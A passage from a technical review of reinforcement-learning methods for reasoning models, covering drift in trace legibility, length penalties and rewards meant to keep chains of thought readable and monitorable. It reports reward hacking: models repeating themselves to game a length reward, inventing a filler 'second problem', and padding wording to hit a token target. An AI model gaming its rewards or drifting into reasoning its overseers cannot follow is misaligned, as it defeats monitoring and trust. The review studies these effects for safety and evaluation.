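Sullivan and Koller add the two base columns together because the columns count different responses. By that count, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama started from 8% and Gemma from 3%, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that these two models had to discover new behavior.

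Since nobody can compute drift directly, Sullivan and Koller measured how well other models could follow the traces. They cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and showed the partial trace, without the question, to three small instruction-tuned models. These models had to predict the author model's answer, whether or not it was right. Because accuracy might affect legibility, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. The table shows the RLVR score minus the SFT score, summed over the whole trace, so a negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

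| Model | Best checkpoints | Similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The pattern matches the prediction, but it has other possible explanations. The RLVR models were compared with SFT models, which had just learned to imitate GSM8K's solutions, rather than with the base models. SFT may have made the traces easier to follow while RLVR left them about as they were. The reader models may also have been trained on GSM8K solutions. Sullivan and Koller avoided training instruction-tuned models because of possible contamination of this kind, but they used such models as readers.

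The position of the answer could also matter, because a reader can guess sooner if the trace states its result early. Roytburg and colleagues, whose test Sullivan and Koller adapted, checked that their rankings held up after they removed the part of each trace that contained the answer. Sullivan and Koller don't report a similar check.

It is also unclear how novel the task was for Llama and Gemma. Low accuracy on one attempt doesn't mean that a model can't solve a problem, as the pass@k results show. Sullivan and Koller used groups of 64 or 128 rollouts because right answers were rare. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 64 will contain at least one success 73% of the time, and training can then make such successes more frequent. Running the base models many times on each problem would show how novel the task was to them.

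Gemma had the lowest starting accuracy but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller explain that when a task is too hard, GRPO gets little training signal and the model can't change much. Aphale and Liu support this with a formula in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. If each of $g$ rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of the advantages is $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$, which is close to zero when success is rare. But the hypothesis predicts little drift on both easy tasks and very hard ones, and three models from three companies aren't enough to test that. Training one model on tasks of graded difficulty would test it better.

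The drift was mild. One RLVR-trained Llama model, asked about the price of grooming a dog, wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", and another trace gave 2 − 25 = 23 instead of 25 − 2 = 23. A Gemma trace wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice and then used "total" for the number of fish sausages. These sentences are easy to follow, although some of the words are wrong. Sullivan and Koller say that nothing in their runs was as illegible as the worst traces from leading models. They used a single dataset because it was the only one they found that had written solutions and that all three models could learn.

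*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) also found a small effect. Training only for correctness gave the least legible traces of the methods tested, but they scored only 2.1 points below the baseline.

### Whether each run drifts in its own direction

Sullivan and Koller repeated the reading test, this time giving each trace to the other four runs of the same model and training method. The RLVR runs scored lower than the SFT runs at reading each other's traces for Llama (by 0.17) and Gemma (by 0.09), but higher for Qwen (by 0.56). Sullivan and Koller conclude that the Llama and Gemma runs each drifted in a different direction, so even a model trained on the same data might not be a reliable monitor.

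A simpler explanation for the result is that all the SFT runs imitated the same solutions, so they ended up with similar styles and could predict each other well. The RLVR traces from Llama and Gemma were also harder for outside readers to follow, and that gap was larger than the gap between runs. If each run had developed its own way of writing, the other runs should have had no advantage over outsiders. This comparison is rough because the two gaps involve different readers. A more direct test would be to check whether each model follows its own partial traces much better than the other four runs do.

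In other experiments, drift had a consistent direction. For instance, some of the SPAR group's nonsense words recurred from run to run. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes multilingual models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Their traces drifted back toward the language that dominated pretraining, even when the question was in another language. Developers can anticipate this kind of drift because they know which language dominated the training data.

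## Length limits and length penalties

The most direct way to shorten reasoning traces is to add a length penalty, a reward term that lowers the score of responses that are too long or miss a target length. The penalty has to be large enough to shorten responses, but not so large that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long right one. Existing designs differ mainly in what they compare a response's length with, such as a fixed cap, a requested length or the lengths of other right answers to the same question. Developers can also shorten traces without changing the reward, by changing the training problems or editing the rollouts.

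### Caps and soft penalties

A rollout that reaches the length cap before giving an answer normally counts as wrong. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the reward noisy, because sound reasoning can be marked wrong just for running long. When the team left truncated rollouts out of the loss, GRPO training of Qwen2.5-32B reached 36% on AIME 2024 instead of 30%.

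Leaving these rollouts out has a drawback, since a loop that runs to the cap then goes unpunished. DAPO also includes a soft overlong penalty, which grows as a response approaches the cap:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

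The cap $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ was 4,096, so the penalty started at 16,384 tokens and reached −1 at the cap. Before the penalty, DAPO gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, and one just under the cap scores about 0, which is still better than any wrong answer. Adding the penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. The penalty makes training more stable but doesn't address redundant checking, because a model can use 16,000 tokens on an easy question without losing any reward.

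### Target lengths

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to write to a length that the user requests. They added an instruction such as "Think for 500 tokens" to each training question, with a target $n^*$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. A response of $n$ tokens then earned

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n^*-n|$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They set $\alpha$ to 0.0003, so missing the target by 600 tokens cost 0.18.

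The model, trained from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR, learned to follow the instruction fairly well. Its average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics tests and 20% to 40% off on other subjects. The 3% figure somewhat understates the error, because responses that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this cancellation, was 18%.

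L1 was about one percentage point less accurate than a model trained under the same 4,000-token cap without length control. With a budget of 512 or 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 points more accurate than budget forcing, the method from *s1* that cuts a trace off or appends "Wait" to reach a set length. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to budget forcing cutting the reasoning off midway. L1 used words for self-correction and verification about half as often in its 512-token responses as in its 4,096-token ones, so it seems to save tokens partly by checking less.

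A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a limit:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

A correct answer exactly at the length limit scores 0.5. Shorter correct answers score more and longer ones score less. Wrong answers always score 0, so a correct answer can never score below a wrong one. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model trained without length control, sometimes using half as many tokens as the exact version.

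The South Korean company Naver used both rewards to train its own reasoning model, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 steps on the exact-length reward and 100 on the maximum-length reward, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### When the penalty outweighs the answer

The SPAR group, whose attempts to produce gibberish appear above, also experimented with token budgets. It used L1's exact reward but usually set $\alpha$ to 0.002, almost seven times as high. The table shows what this does when the target is 500 tokens. (The last column assumes that L1-Max also uses an $\alpha$ of 0.0003.)

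| Response | Exact, α = 0.0003 | Exact, α = 0.002 | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Right, 500 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Right, 1,100 tokens | 0.82 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,100 tokens | −0.18 | −1.20 | 0 |

With the higher $\alpha$ and a requested length of 500 tokens, a right answer of 1,100 tokens scores −0.2, while a wrong answer of 500 tokens scores 0. A right answer that misses the requested length by more than $1/\alpha$ tokens scores below a wrong answer that matches it. This threshold is 500 tokens with the SPAR group's setting and about 3,300 with L1's.

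The group trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Big-Math, hoping that tight budgets would push the model into a compressed style that was effective but unreadable to people. The first run mixed budgets of 10 and 500 tokens. After 8,000 examples, the model wrote about 270 tokens on problems with a budget of 10 and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% of those with a budget of 500.

In a longer run, the group gave every problem a budget of 50 tokens and trained on about 30,000 examples. By the end, the model had mostly stopped doing useful computation and was adjusting its wording to reach exactly 50 tokens. The response that the group printed had the wrong answer.

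The size of the penalty doesn't fully explain this collapse. With a 50-token target, a correct 270-token answer still scores 0.56, while a wrong 50-token answer scores 0. A model that kept writing 270 tokens and getting 86.5% of problems right would average about 0.43. To score higher by guessing in 50 tokens, it would have to guess right more than about 43% of the time. The group noticed that even the training reward could fall on long runs, which is strange for a method meant to increase it.

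GRPO's division by the standard deviation could be responsible. Suppose all four rollouts for a question are right, two with exactly 50 tokens and two with 60. Their rewards are 1 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so their advantages are +1 and −1. A difference of ten tokens then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong in an evenly split group. If all four are wrong, the two that hit the target length still get an advantage of +1. Without a length penalty, neither group would affect training. Dr. GRPO drops this division, so training with it would be a good test of this explanation.

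The group then added a window of $w$ tokens on either side of the target in which there is no penalty:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\max\big(0,\;|n^*-n|-w\big)$$

This worked somewhat better on long runs, as one would expect if small differences in length had been the problem. But accuracy still fell from a peak of 80% to 47% when a 50-token window was combined with budgets that shrank from 300–500 tokens to 0–200. Responses were about 180 tokens long almost regardless of the exact budget. In another run, increasing the penalty gradually delayed the effect but made little difference to the final result.

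The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that length penalties often make accuracy collapse abruptly, sometimes early in training. It describes a remedy, GRPO-λ, which penalizes length only on the questions the model currently gets right most often.

### When longer text earns more reward

An exact target also penalizes responses for being too short. In the table, a correct answer of 200 tokens scores 0.40 with the higher $\alpha$, and adding 300 tokens of harmless filler would raise the score to 1. The SPAR group found that its model, given a budget of 500 tokens, sometimes finished the problem and then made up a "second problem" to fill the space.

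Padding can also turn into gibberish. A researcher who commented on the SPAR runs had trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to forecast prediction markets, and its traces kept getting shorter, apparently because it couldn't reason productively about the questions. He added a penalty for traces whose length was too far from a target. A target of 600 tokens with a window of 400 on either side gave normal text, but a target of 1,000 with a window of 200 produced odd, disjointed sentences, and a target of about 1,600 produced complete nonsense. His report is informal and he had deleted the logs, but it suggests that a length reward can damage the language of a trace when the model has nothing useful to add.

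Some rewards encourage length only when the answer is wrong. The idea is that a model that fails on a question should think for longer, while one that succeeds should be brief. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used a cosine curve for this:

$$r(n)=r_L+\tfrac12(r_0-r_L)\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi n}{L}\Big)$$

The reward changes smoothly from $r_0$ for a very short response to $r_L$ at the maximum length $L$. A short response gets a higher reward than a long one if its answer is right ($r_0 > r_L$) and a lower reward if it is wrong ($r_0 < r_L$). The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the reward as a way to stabilize the growth of traces. It also lists AutoThink, whose reward has the same shape. GRPO's division by response length unintentionally has a similar effect.

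Yeo and colleagues found that models eventually exploited their reward by repeating themselves to lengthen their responses to hard questions, which reduced the penalty without solving anything. The researchers countered this by penalizing repeated phrases, detected as sequences of tokens that had already appeared in the response. This worked best when they applied the penalty to the repeated tokens rather than the whole response. Such a penalty can reduce word-for-word loops, but it will miss a redundant check that uses new wording or a different method.

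### Comparisons with other right answers

A sensible length varies from question to question, so some methods compare a response with other right answers to the same question. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, place Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the models trained with comparisons inside a group of rollouts. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, describe another method, Arora and Zanette's RLOO-LP, which uses the reward

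$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\Big(\frac{n-\mu}{s}\Big)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of right answers to the question, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the right answers have 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, they earn 0.89, 0.75 and 0.61. Wrong answers earn 0, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one as long as $\alpha$ is below 1.

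However, the pressure to be brief never goes away. Right answers of 40, 80 and 120 tokens would earn the same three rewards, so the longest would still do worst. If every rollout is right, the longest also gets a negative advantage, which discourages reasoning that worked. DRPO, another method that Nohara and colleagues tested, avoids this by giving each right answer a positive weight:

$$\omega=\exp\left(\frac{1-n/C}{\lambda}\right)$$

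$C$ is the maximum length, and a smaller $\lambda$ favors short answers more strongly. If $C$ is 16,000, a correct 4,000-token answer has 1.3 times the weight of a correct 8,000-token answer when $\lambda$ is 1, and 12 times when $\lambda$ is 0.1. Training still reinforces both answers.

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) takes difficulty into account by measuring the share $p$ of the $G$ rollouts that are right:

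$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\beta\,n\,\max\big(p,\tfrac1G\big)$$

With 16 rollouts and a $\beta$ of 0.0001, ALP deducts 0.375 from the score of a 4,000-token response if fifteen rollouts are correct, but only 0.025 if one is. It therefore penalizes long reasoning less on hard questions. However, the penalty has no upper limit. On a question with fifteen correct rollouts, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens would score −0.13, slightly below a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, at −0.09.

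Difficulty only roughly indicates which parts of a trace are redundant. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, DeCS finds the shortest opening of a trace that reaches the right answer and penalizes redundant tokens after it. Dynamic Rollout Editing works on much the same principle.

*HAPO* (History-Aware Policy Optimization, 2025) compares each response with the model's own earlier correct answers to the same problem. If $h$ is the length of the shortest correct answer so far, training rewards a new correct answer of length $n$ for being shorter than $h$, then updates $h$ to $\min(h,n)$. For example, if $h$ is 900 tokens, a correct answer of 700 tokens would earn the reward, and later answers would have to be shorter than 700. The paper reports much shorter responses with accuracy maintained, and a better balance between length and accuracy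 than earlier methods. A possible weakness is that a lucky guess with almost no reasoning could make $h$ too small for any proper solution to match.

A developer could also have a language model judge how concise each trace is and add its score to the reward. Unlike a token count, a judge can in principle distinguish a useful explanation from a repeated check. The SPAR group's readability judge considered whether a response was too terse or too verbose, but the group used its scores only for evaluation. A model trained on such scores could learn to exploit the judge, which is why DeepSeek avoided neural reward models.

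### Keeping easy problems

Training sets often leave out easy problems. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, argue that this teaches models to associate success with long responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking with GRPO and a reward for correctness alone, but kept a large share of moderately easy problems. They removed only problems the model had solved in all 16 trial attempts. A second training stage used harder problems. Both stages capped rollouts at about 16,000 tokens.

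The table compares the model before training and after both stages, with a limit of 42,000 tokens during testing. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K, and Omni-Hard is a set of 100 olympiad problems.

| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained | Tokens, original | Tokens, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 9,368 |
| GPQA Diamond | 67.2% | 70.2% | 8,882 | 6,290 |
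| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,162 |
| GSM-Plus | 89.1% | 89.0% | 1,792 | 1,893 |
| Omni-Hard | 4.6% | 47.4% | 29,642 | 11,612 |

On AIME 2025, the responses became less than half as long, and accuracy fell by one problem out of 30. The model reached that accuracy only after the second stage of training. After the first stage, which used the easy problems, responses averaged 10,604 tokens, but accuracy was 60%, four problems below the original model.

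Bounhar and colleagues also report that average accuracy over six tests rose from 61.7% to 68.6%. The whole increase comes from Omni-Hard, and the average of the other five fell slightly. The original model's 4.6% on Omni-Hard is suspiciously low, since SmolLM3-3B, a generally weaker model, scored 35%. Many of the original model's very long responses may have hit the length limit.

It isn't clear how much the easy problems contributed. More than 15% of rollouts hit the cap at the start of training, so the cap itself pushed the model to write less. Bounhar and colleagues compare their model with its starting point, but a run with the same cap and only hard problems would have been more informative. The two influences may also work together, because an easy problem can provide a strong signal against very long responses. If fifteen of sixteen rollouts solve the problem and the last one runs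 into the cap, that one gets an advantage of −3.87, while each success gets only +0.26.

The paper also offers an argument from information theory for why models become verbose. On average, conditioning on one more token $z_{t+1}$ can't increase the uncertainty about the final answer $Y$:

$$H(Y\mid x,z_{\le t+1})\le H(Y\mid x,z_{\le t})$$

Bounhar and colleagues conclude that a model can reduce its uncertainty just by writing more. But the inequality still holds when uncertainty stays the same, as it would after an uninformative token. A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer. The argument shows that extra text needn't hurt, but it doesn't explain why models would produce it.

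### Truncating unusually long rollouts

Wu and colleagues found that a model's responses grew longer during reinforcement learning even on problems it already solved in every rollout. They call this length shift. These problems gave no training signal. Words such as "however" and "wait" also became more common on both easy and hard problems. The researchers argue that the model applies habits learned on hard problems to easy ones because the same network handles both. Supervised fine-tuning also lengthened responses to easy problems, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

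Their remedy is Dynamic Outlier Truncation (DOT), which applies only when every rollout for a question is right. It calculates a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths:

$$T=\mu_L+3\sigma_L$$

DOT cuts a rollout at $T$ if this would remove at least 32 tokens, and the verifier then checks it again. The shortened rollout will normally fail because the answer comes at the end. Suppose all 32 rollouts in a group are correct, 31 with 1,000 tokens each and one with 5,000. The threshold $T$ is then about 3,200 tokens, so DOT cuts the long rollout. That rollout fails and gets an advantage of −5.57, while the others get +0.18 each. DOT therefore acts as a severe length penalty on a few rollouts, although the rule for scoring answers hasn't changed.

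This helps explain how DOT can influence training even though it changes fewer than 0.5% of responses. DOT also needs fairly large groups, because in a group of ten or fewer, no rollout can be more than three standard deviations above the mean, and DOT would never take effect. Wu and colleagues used groups of 32.

They trained three distilled R1 models with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and obtained these results on AIME 2024:

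| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, DOT | Tokens, original | Tokens, DOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.0% | 52.2% | 15,498 | 5,151 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1% | 62.6% | 13,088 | 4,903 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.4% | 73.2% | 10,299 | 4,151 |

Truncation accounts for about a sixth of the reduction in length and almost none of the gain in accuracy. When Wu and colleagues removed DOT and kept the rest of the training recipe, the smallest model still reached 51.5% with 6,879 tokens. The cap probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since the original model's average response was nearly twice as long as the cap allowed.

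The ablations show why truncation has to be selective. Applying it to groups that contained wrong answers lowered accuracy to 47.8%, and lowering the threshold to one or two standard deviations made training collapse. With a stricter cap of 4,000 tokens, the largest model's accuracy fell to 65.3%, about 7 points below its starting accuracy.

Training only on the shortest responses is a simpler way to favor brevity without changing the reward. Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) does this, but Nohara and colleagues couldn't reproduce its benefits. When they sampled 16 rollouts per question and trained on the shortest eight, responses became longer than without the filter. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong answers, so training never penalized them.

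### How short is too short

Nohara and colleagues tried to find the length at which accuracy is highest. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO at various strengths, and also without an explicit penalty. For Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used only ALP and an unpenalized baseline.

Accuracy often rose with average length up to a point and then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the model without a penalty got 19.5% right with over 12,000. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed the same pattern on four mathematics tests and two programming tests. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens didn't change the pattern, so the limit doesn't explain why the long responses were worse.

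On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy rose with length throughout for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length therefore depends on the problems, and a penalty that improves results on one year's competition can lower them on the next year's.

The best trace length also depends on how people use the model. Nohara and colleagues sampled each question many times and measured mode accuracy, which is how often the most common answer is right. It often kept improving with length after the accuracy of single responses had stopped improving. Suppose a model with short traces answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right every time and the second right four times, giving the same wrong answer the other six. With longer traces, it gets the first right seven times and the second six times.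 Average accuracy falls from 70% to 65%, but the most common answer is now right on both questions instead of one.

The researchers measure this scatter as mode leakage, the average share of responses that differ from the most common answer:

$$\text{mode leakage}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\big(1-p_q^{\text{mode}}\big)$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of responses to question $q$ that give its most common answer. In the example, leakage rises from 0.20 to 0.35. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, leakage was lowest near the length with the best single-response accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. A user who samples one response may therefore do better with a moderate length, while one who takes a majority vote may benefit from longer traces, though this takes much more computation.

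These comparisons are between separately trained models, so they don't show that shortening a particular trace would make it more accurate. A penalty changes what a model learns as well as how much it writes. The best penalty strength varied by method and model, and the researchers had to find it by trial and error.

### Short traces and clear ones

A length penalty weighs every token equally, whether it belongs to a repeated check or to the explanation that makes a solution understandable. In the invented trace about multiples of 7, the penalty would favor removing the two recounts, which would also help a reader. But if the model could find the answer without writing anything, the penalty would equally favor removing the opening paragraph and leaving only "Answer: 6". An explanation that helps the reader but not the model is filler in the sense used here, so a strong length penalty will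 tend to remove it.

Aggarwal and Welleck, Bounhar and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Nohara and colleagues all judge their methods mainly by accuracy and token counts, which can't detect this loss. The SPAR group examined the text of its shortened traces, which was generally legible but not always coherent.

The SPAR group finds it somewhat reassuring that its token budgets produced no working shorthand, because developers now train many leading models with such budgets. Its 7-billion-parameter model may not have been capable of inventing one. The group acknowledges that a larger model, or a better reward function, might compress its reasoning without losing so much accuracy.

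## Rewards and training set-ups that keep traces readable

Developers who want readable traces, not just short ones, need methods that target readability. Most of these methods either show the model clear examples before reinforcement learning or change the training so that confusing text earns less reward. They have mostly caused little loss of accuracy, but some have also changed the text very little.

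### DeepSeek-R1's readable examples

DeepSeek made R1 easier to read than R1-Zero mainly to give users a better product. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned the base model on rewritten R1-Zero traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero generated several attempts at each of several thousand problems, and a program discarded those with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then reworded the remaining traces and translated each into the language of its question, and people checked the results.

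DeepSeek's researchers were concerned that R1-Zero's raw traces might contain useful ways of reasoning that people don't use, and that rewriting could remove them. They also thought users might trust a trace too readily because it sounds human.

The table shows accuracy at several stages of training. CNMO is a Chinese high-school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after readable examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
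|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1-Zero had been through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and the model in the second column had been through none, so the 19-point gap between them on AIME should not be attributed to readability. The second model's 59.0% is also far above the 15.6% that R1-Zero scored before its training.

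A fairer comparison is between R1-Zero and R1 after its first reinforcement learning stage, when R1 scored 4 points lower on AIME, 5 lower on GPQA Diamond and 14 lower on CNMO, but 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because that stage also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language.

DeepSeek trained the final model on about 800,000 further examples, again leaving out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last reinforcement learning stage, it lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text. The SPAR group saw the same effect when it raised the temperature on purpose to produce gibberish.

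### A reward for keeping to one language

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

DeepSeek added this reward to the others. Without the format reward, a correct answer with half its trace in the wrong language earns 1.5, and a wrong answer with its whole trace in the target language earns 1. A correct answer never scores below a wrong one, but the two tie if the correct answer's trace is entirely in the wrong language and the wrong answer's is entirely in the target language.

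To measure how much this reward lowers performance, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The reward kept language consistency stable during training, while the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. The reward left accuracy about the same on mathematics and lowered it slightly on programming.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which probably makes this reward more effective than its size suggests, as with small differences in length. If three of four correct rollouts are entirely in English and the fourth is 98% English, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73.

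The reward is calculated by counting words, without regard to their meaning. The R1 trace that Jose's judge scored 8 for illegibility contains "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", which would receive nearly the maximum reward because almost every word is English. In the invented trace about multiples of 7, 奇数 would lower the reward even though a bilingual reader understands it, while "tidy hence" would not.

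### Tandem RLVR

A more direct way to encourage usable text is to make a second model use it. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, do this by having two models write each rollout together. Members of the same team had already helped to test the idea in chess and on GSM8K, where it taught a language model to use less jargon. Tandem RLVR applies it to the longer traces of current reasoning training:

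1. The developer makes two copies of the same model. One copy, the senior, will learn, while the other, the junior, stays frozen.
2. The two models write a single response. At each new word, a fair coin flip decides which of them continues.
3. The verifier gives the finished response 1 or 0, whichever model wrote the answer.
4. GRPO computes advantages as usual but updates the senior only on the tokens that the senior wrote.

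Leaving out the clip, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,a_t=\text{senior}}A_t\,\log\pi_{\text{senior}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the model that wrote token $y_t$. The reward has no term for style. But if the senior writes "cnt-fin marg", the junior may have to write the next word, and if it loses the thread, the response may fail and the senior's tokens get a negative advantage. Text that doesn't confuse the junior costs nothing, so the method puts no direct pressure on harmless filler.

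Switching at the end of each sentence would be simpler, but the senior could keep control by never ending a sentence. Switching at every token would split words. Formulas can run for many tokens without a new word, so the program also flips the coin after 32 tokens without one.

Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 competition problems and compared the result with ordinary GRPO. During testing, the senior and junior switched at each blank line, so each wrote a whole reasoning step. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in at least one of four attempts, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows the junior's cross-entropy on text the senior wrote alone, where lower numbers mean better predictions.

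| Training | Senior alone | With junior | Share of solo score kept | Cross-entropy (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.56% | 52.40% | 94.3% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 95.2% | 0.114 |
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0.001 | 55.24% | 52.09% | 94.3% | 0.131 |
| GRPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 50.15% | 49.15% | 98.0% | 0.114 |
| Tandem RLVR | 54.85% | 54.74% | 99.8% | 0.118 |

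The Tandem RLVR senior kept 99.8% of its solo score when the junior shared the work, while the GRPO senior kept 94.3%. The scores' standard errors are about 2 points, roughly equal to the gap between the two methods in the "With junior" column. A paired comparison on the same problems from three of the four test sets gives firmer evidence of a difference (1.9 points, p = 0.01).

The improvement in prediction was small. A cross-entropy of 0.129 means the junior gave the senior's tokens a typical probability of 87.9%, and 0.118 means 88.9%. There was no difference on AIME.

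Some of that improvement may come from shorter training. Jiao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best validation score for each method, which was step 120 for Tandem RLVR and step 200 for GRPO. At step 120, the GRPO senior wrote slightly more predictable text than the Tandem RLVR senior but solved fewer problems. Shorter training doesn't explain the better teamwork, since at step 120 the GRPO senior kept only 95.2% of its score.

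### Pulling the senior toward the junior

The obvious alternative is to add an ordinary KL term to GRPO, since the junior would also be its reference model. With a coefficient of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the KL term made almost no difference. With 0.1, the senior kept 98.0% of its solo score, but the solo score itself fell by more than five points.

This loss resembles the conflict between limiting drift and earning reward in Sullivan and Koller's Theorem 3, but Tandem RLVR largely avoided it. This is probably because a KL term penalizes every departure from the junior's probabilities, including those that solve problems, while a tandem rollout penalizes a departure only if it leads to a wrong answer. However, Jiao and colleagues tried only these two coefficients, and one between them might have done better.

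Ordinary GRPO also produced little unreadable text in this experiment, so Tandem RLVR had little to prevent. Ordinary GRPO mostly led the model to use more headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, while Tandem RLVR led it to use more phrases that connect one step to the next, such as "This gives". Rollouts were capped at 3,000 tokens, so the method remains untested on the very long traces where other researchers have reported illegible text.

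Successful teamwork also does not show that the junior understood the senior, because the junior might have solved parts of the problem independently or the senior might have corrected its mistakes. All the results come from one 4-billion-parameter model working on mathematics, and no people read the traces. The junior was also an earlier version of the senior, with the same habits, so text that suits it may not suit a person. Jiao and colleagues suggest training with a variety of juniors, or with juniors matched to human levels of skill.

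Running two models halves the speed of generation. Tandem RLVR took 9.4 hours to reach its chosen checkpoint, while GRPO took 7.8 hours despite running for 80 more steps.

### Traces that a reader can check

A reader may be able to check someone's reasoning without being able to continue it. For example, they can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 even if they couldn't have found those factors. Prover–verifier games, which Kirchner and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, train a model to write solutions that a second, learned model can check. The first model may be able to exploit weaknesses in the learned verifier, and DeepSeek objected to neural reward models for the same reason.

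A trace that is easy to check may still have played no part in producing the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) therefore measure whether a trace can be checked separately from whether it contributes to the answer.

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut a trace of $T$ tokens after each token $k$, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its eventual answer. They compare this with the probability after the full trace, $p_T$:

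$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 25% during the first half of a trace and 100% afterwards. The divergence is 0.38 for the first half and zero for the second, so the CIR is 0.19. A model that was certain from the start would score zero. Redundant checking lowers the score too, because it adds tokens after the answer has settled.

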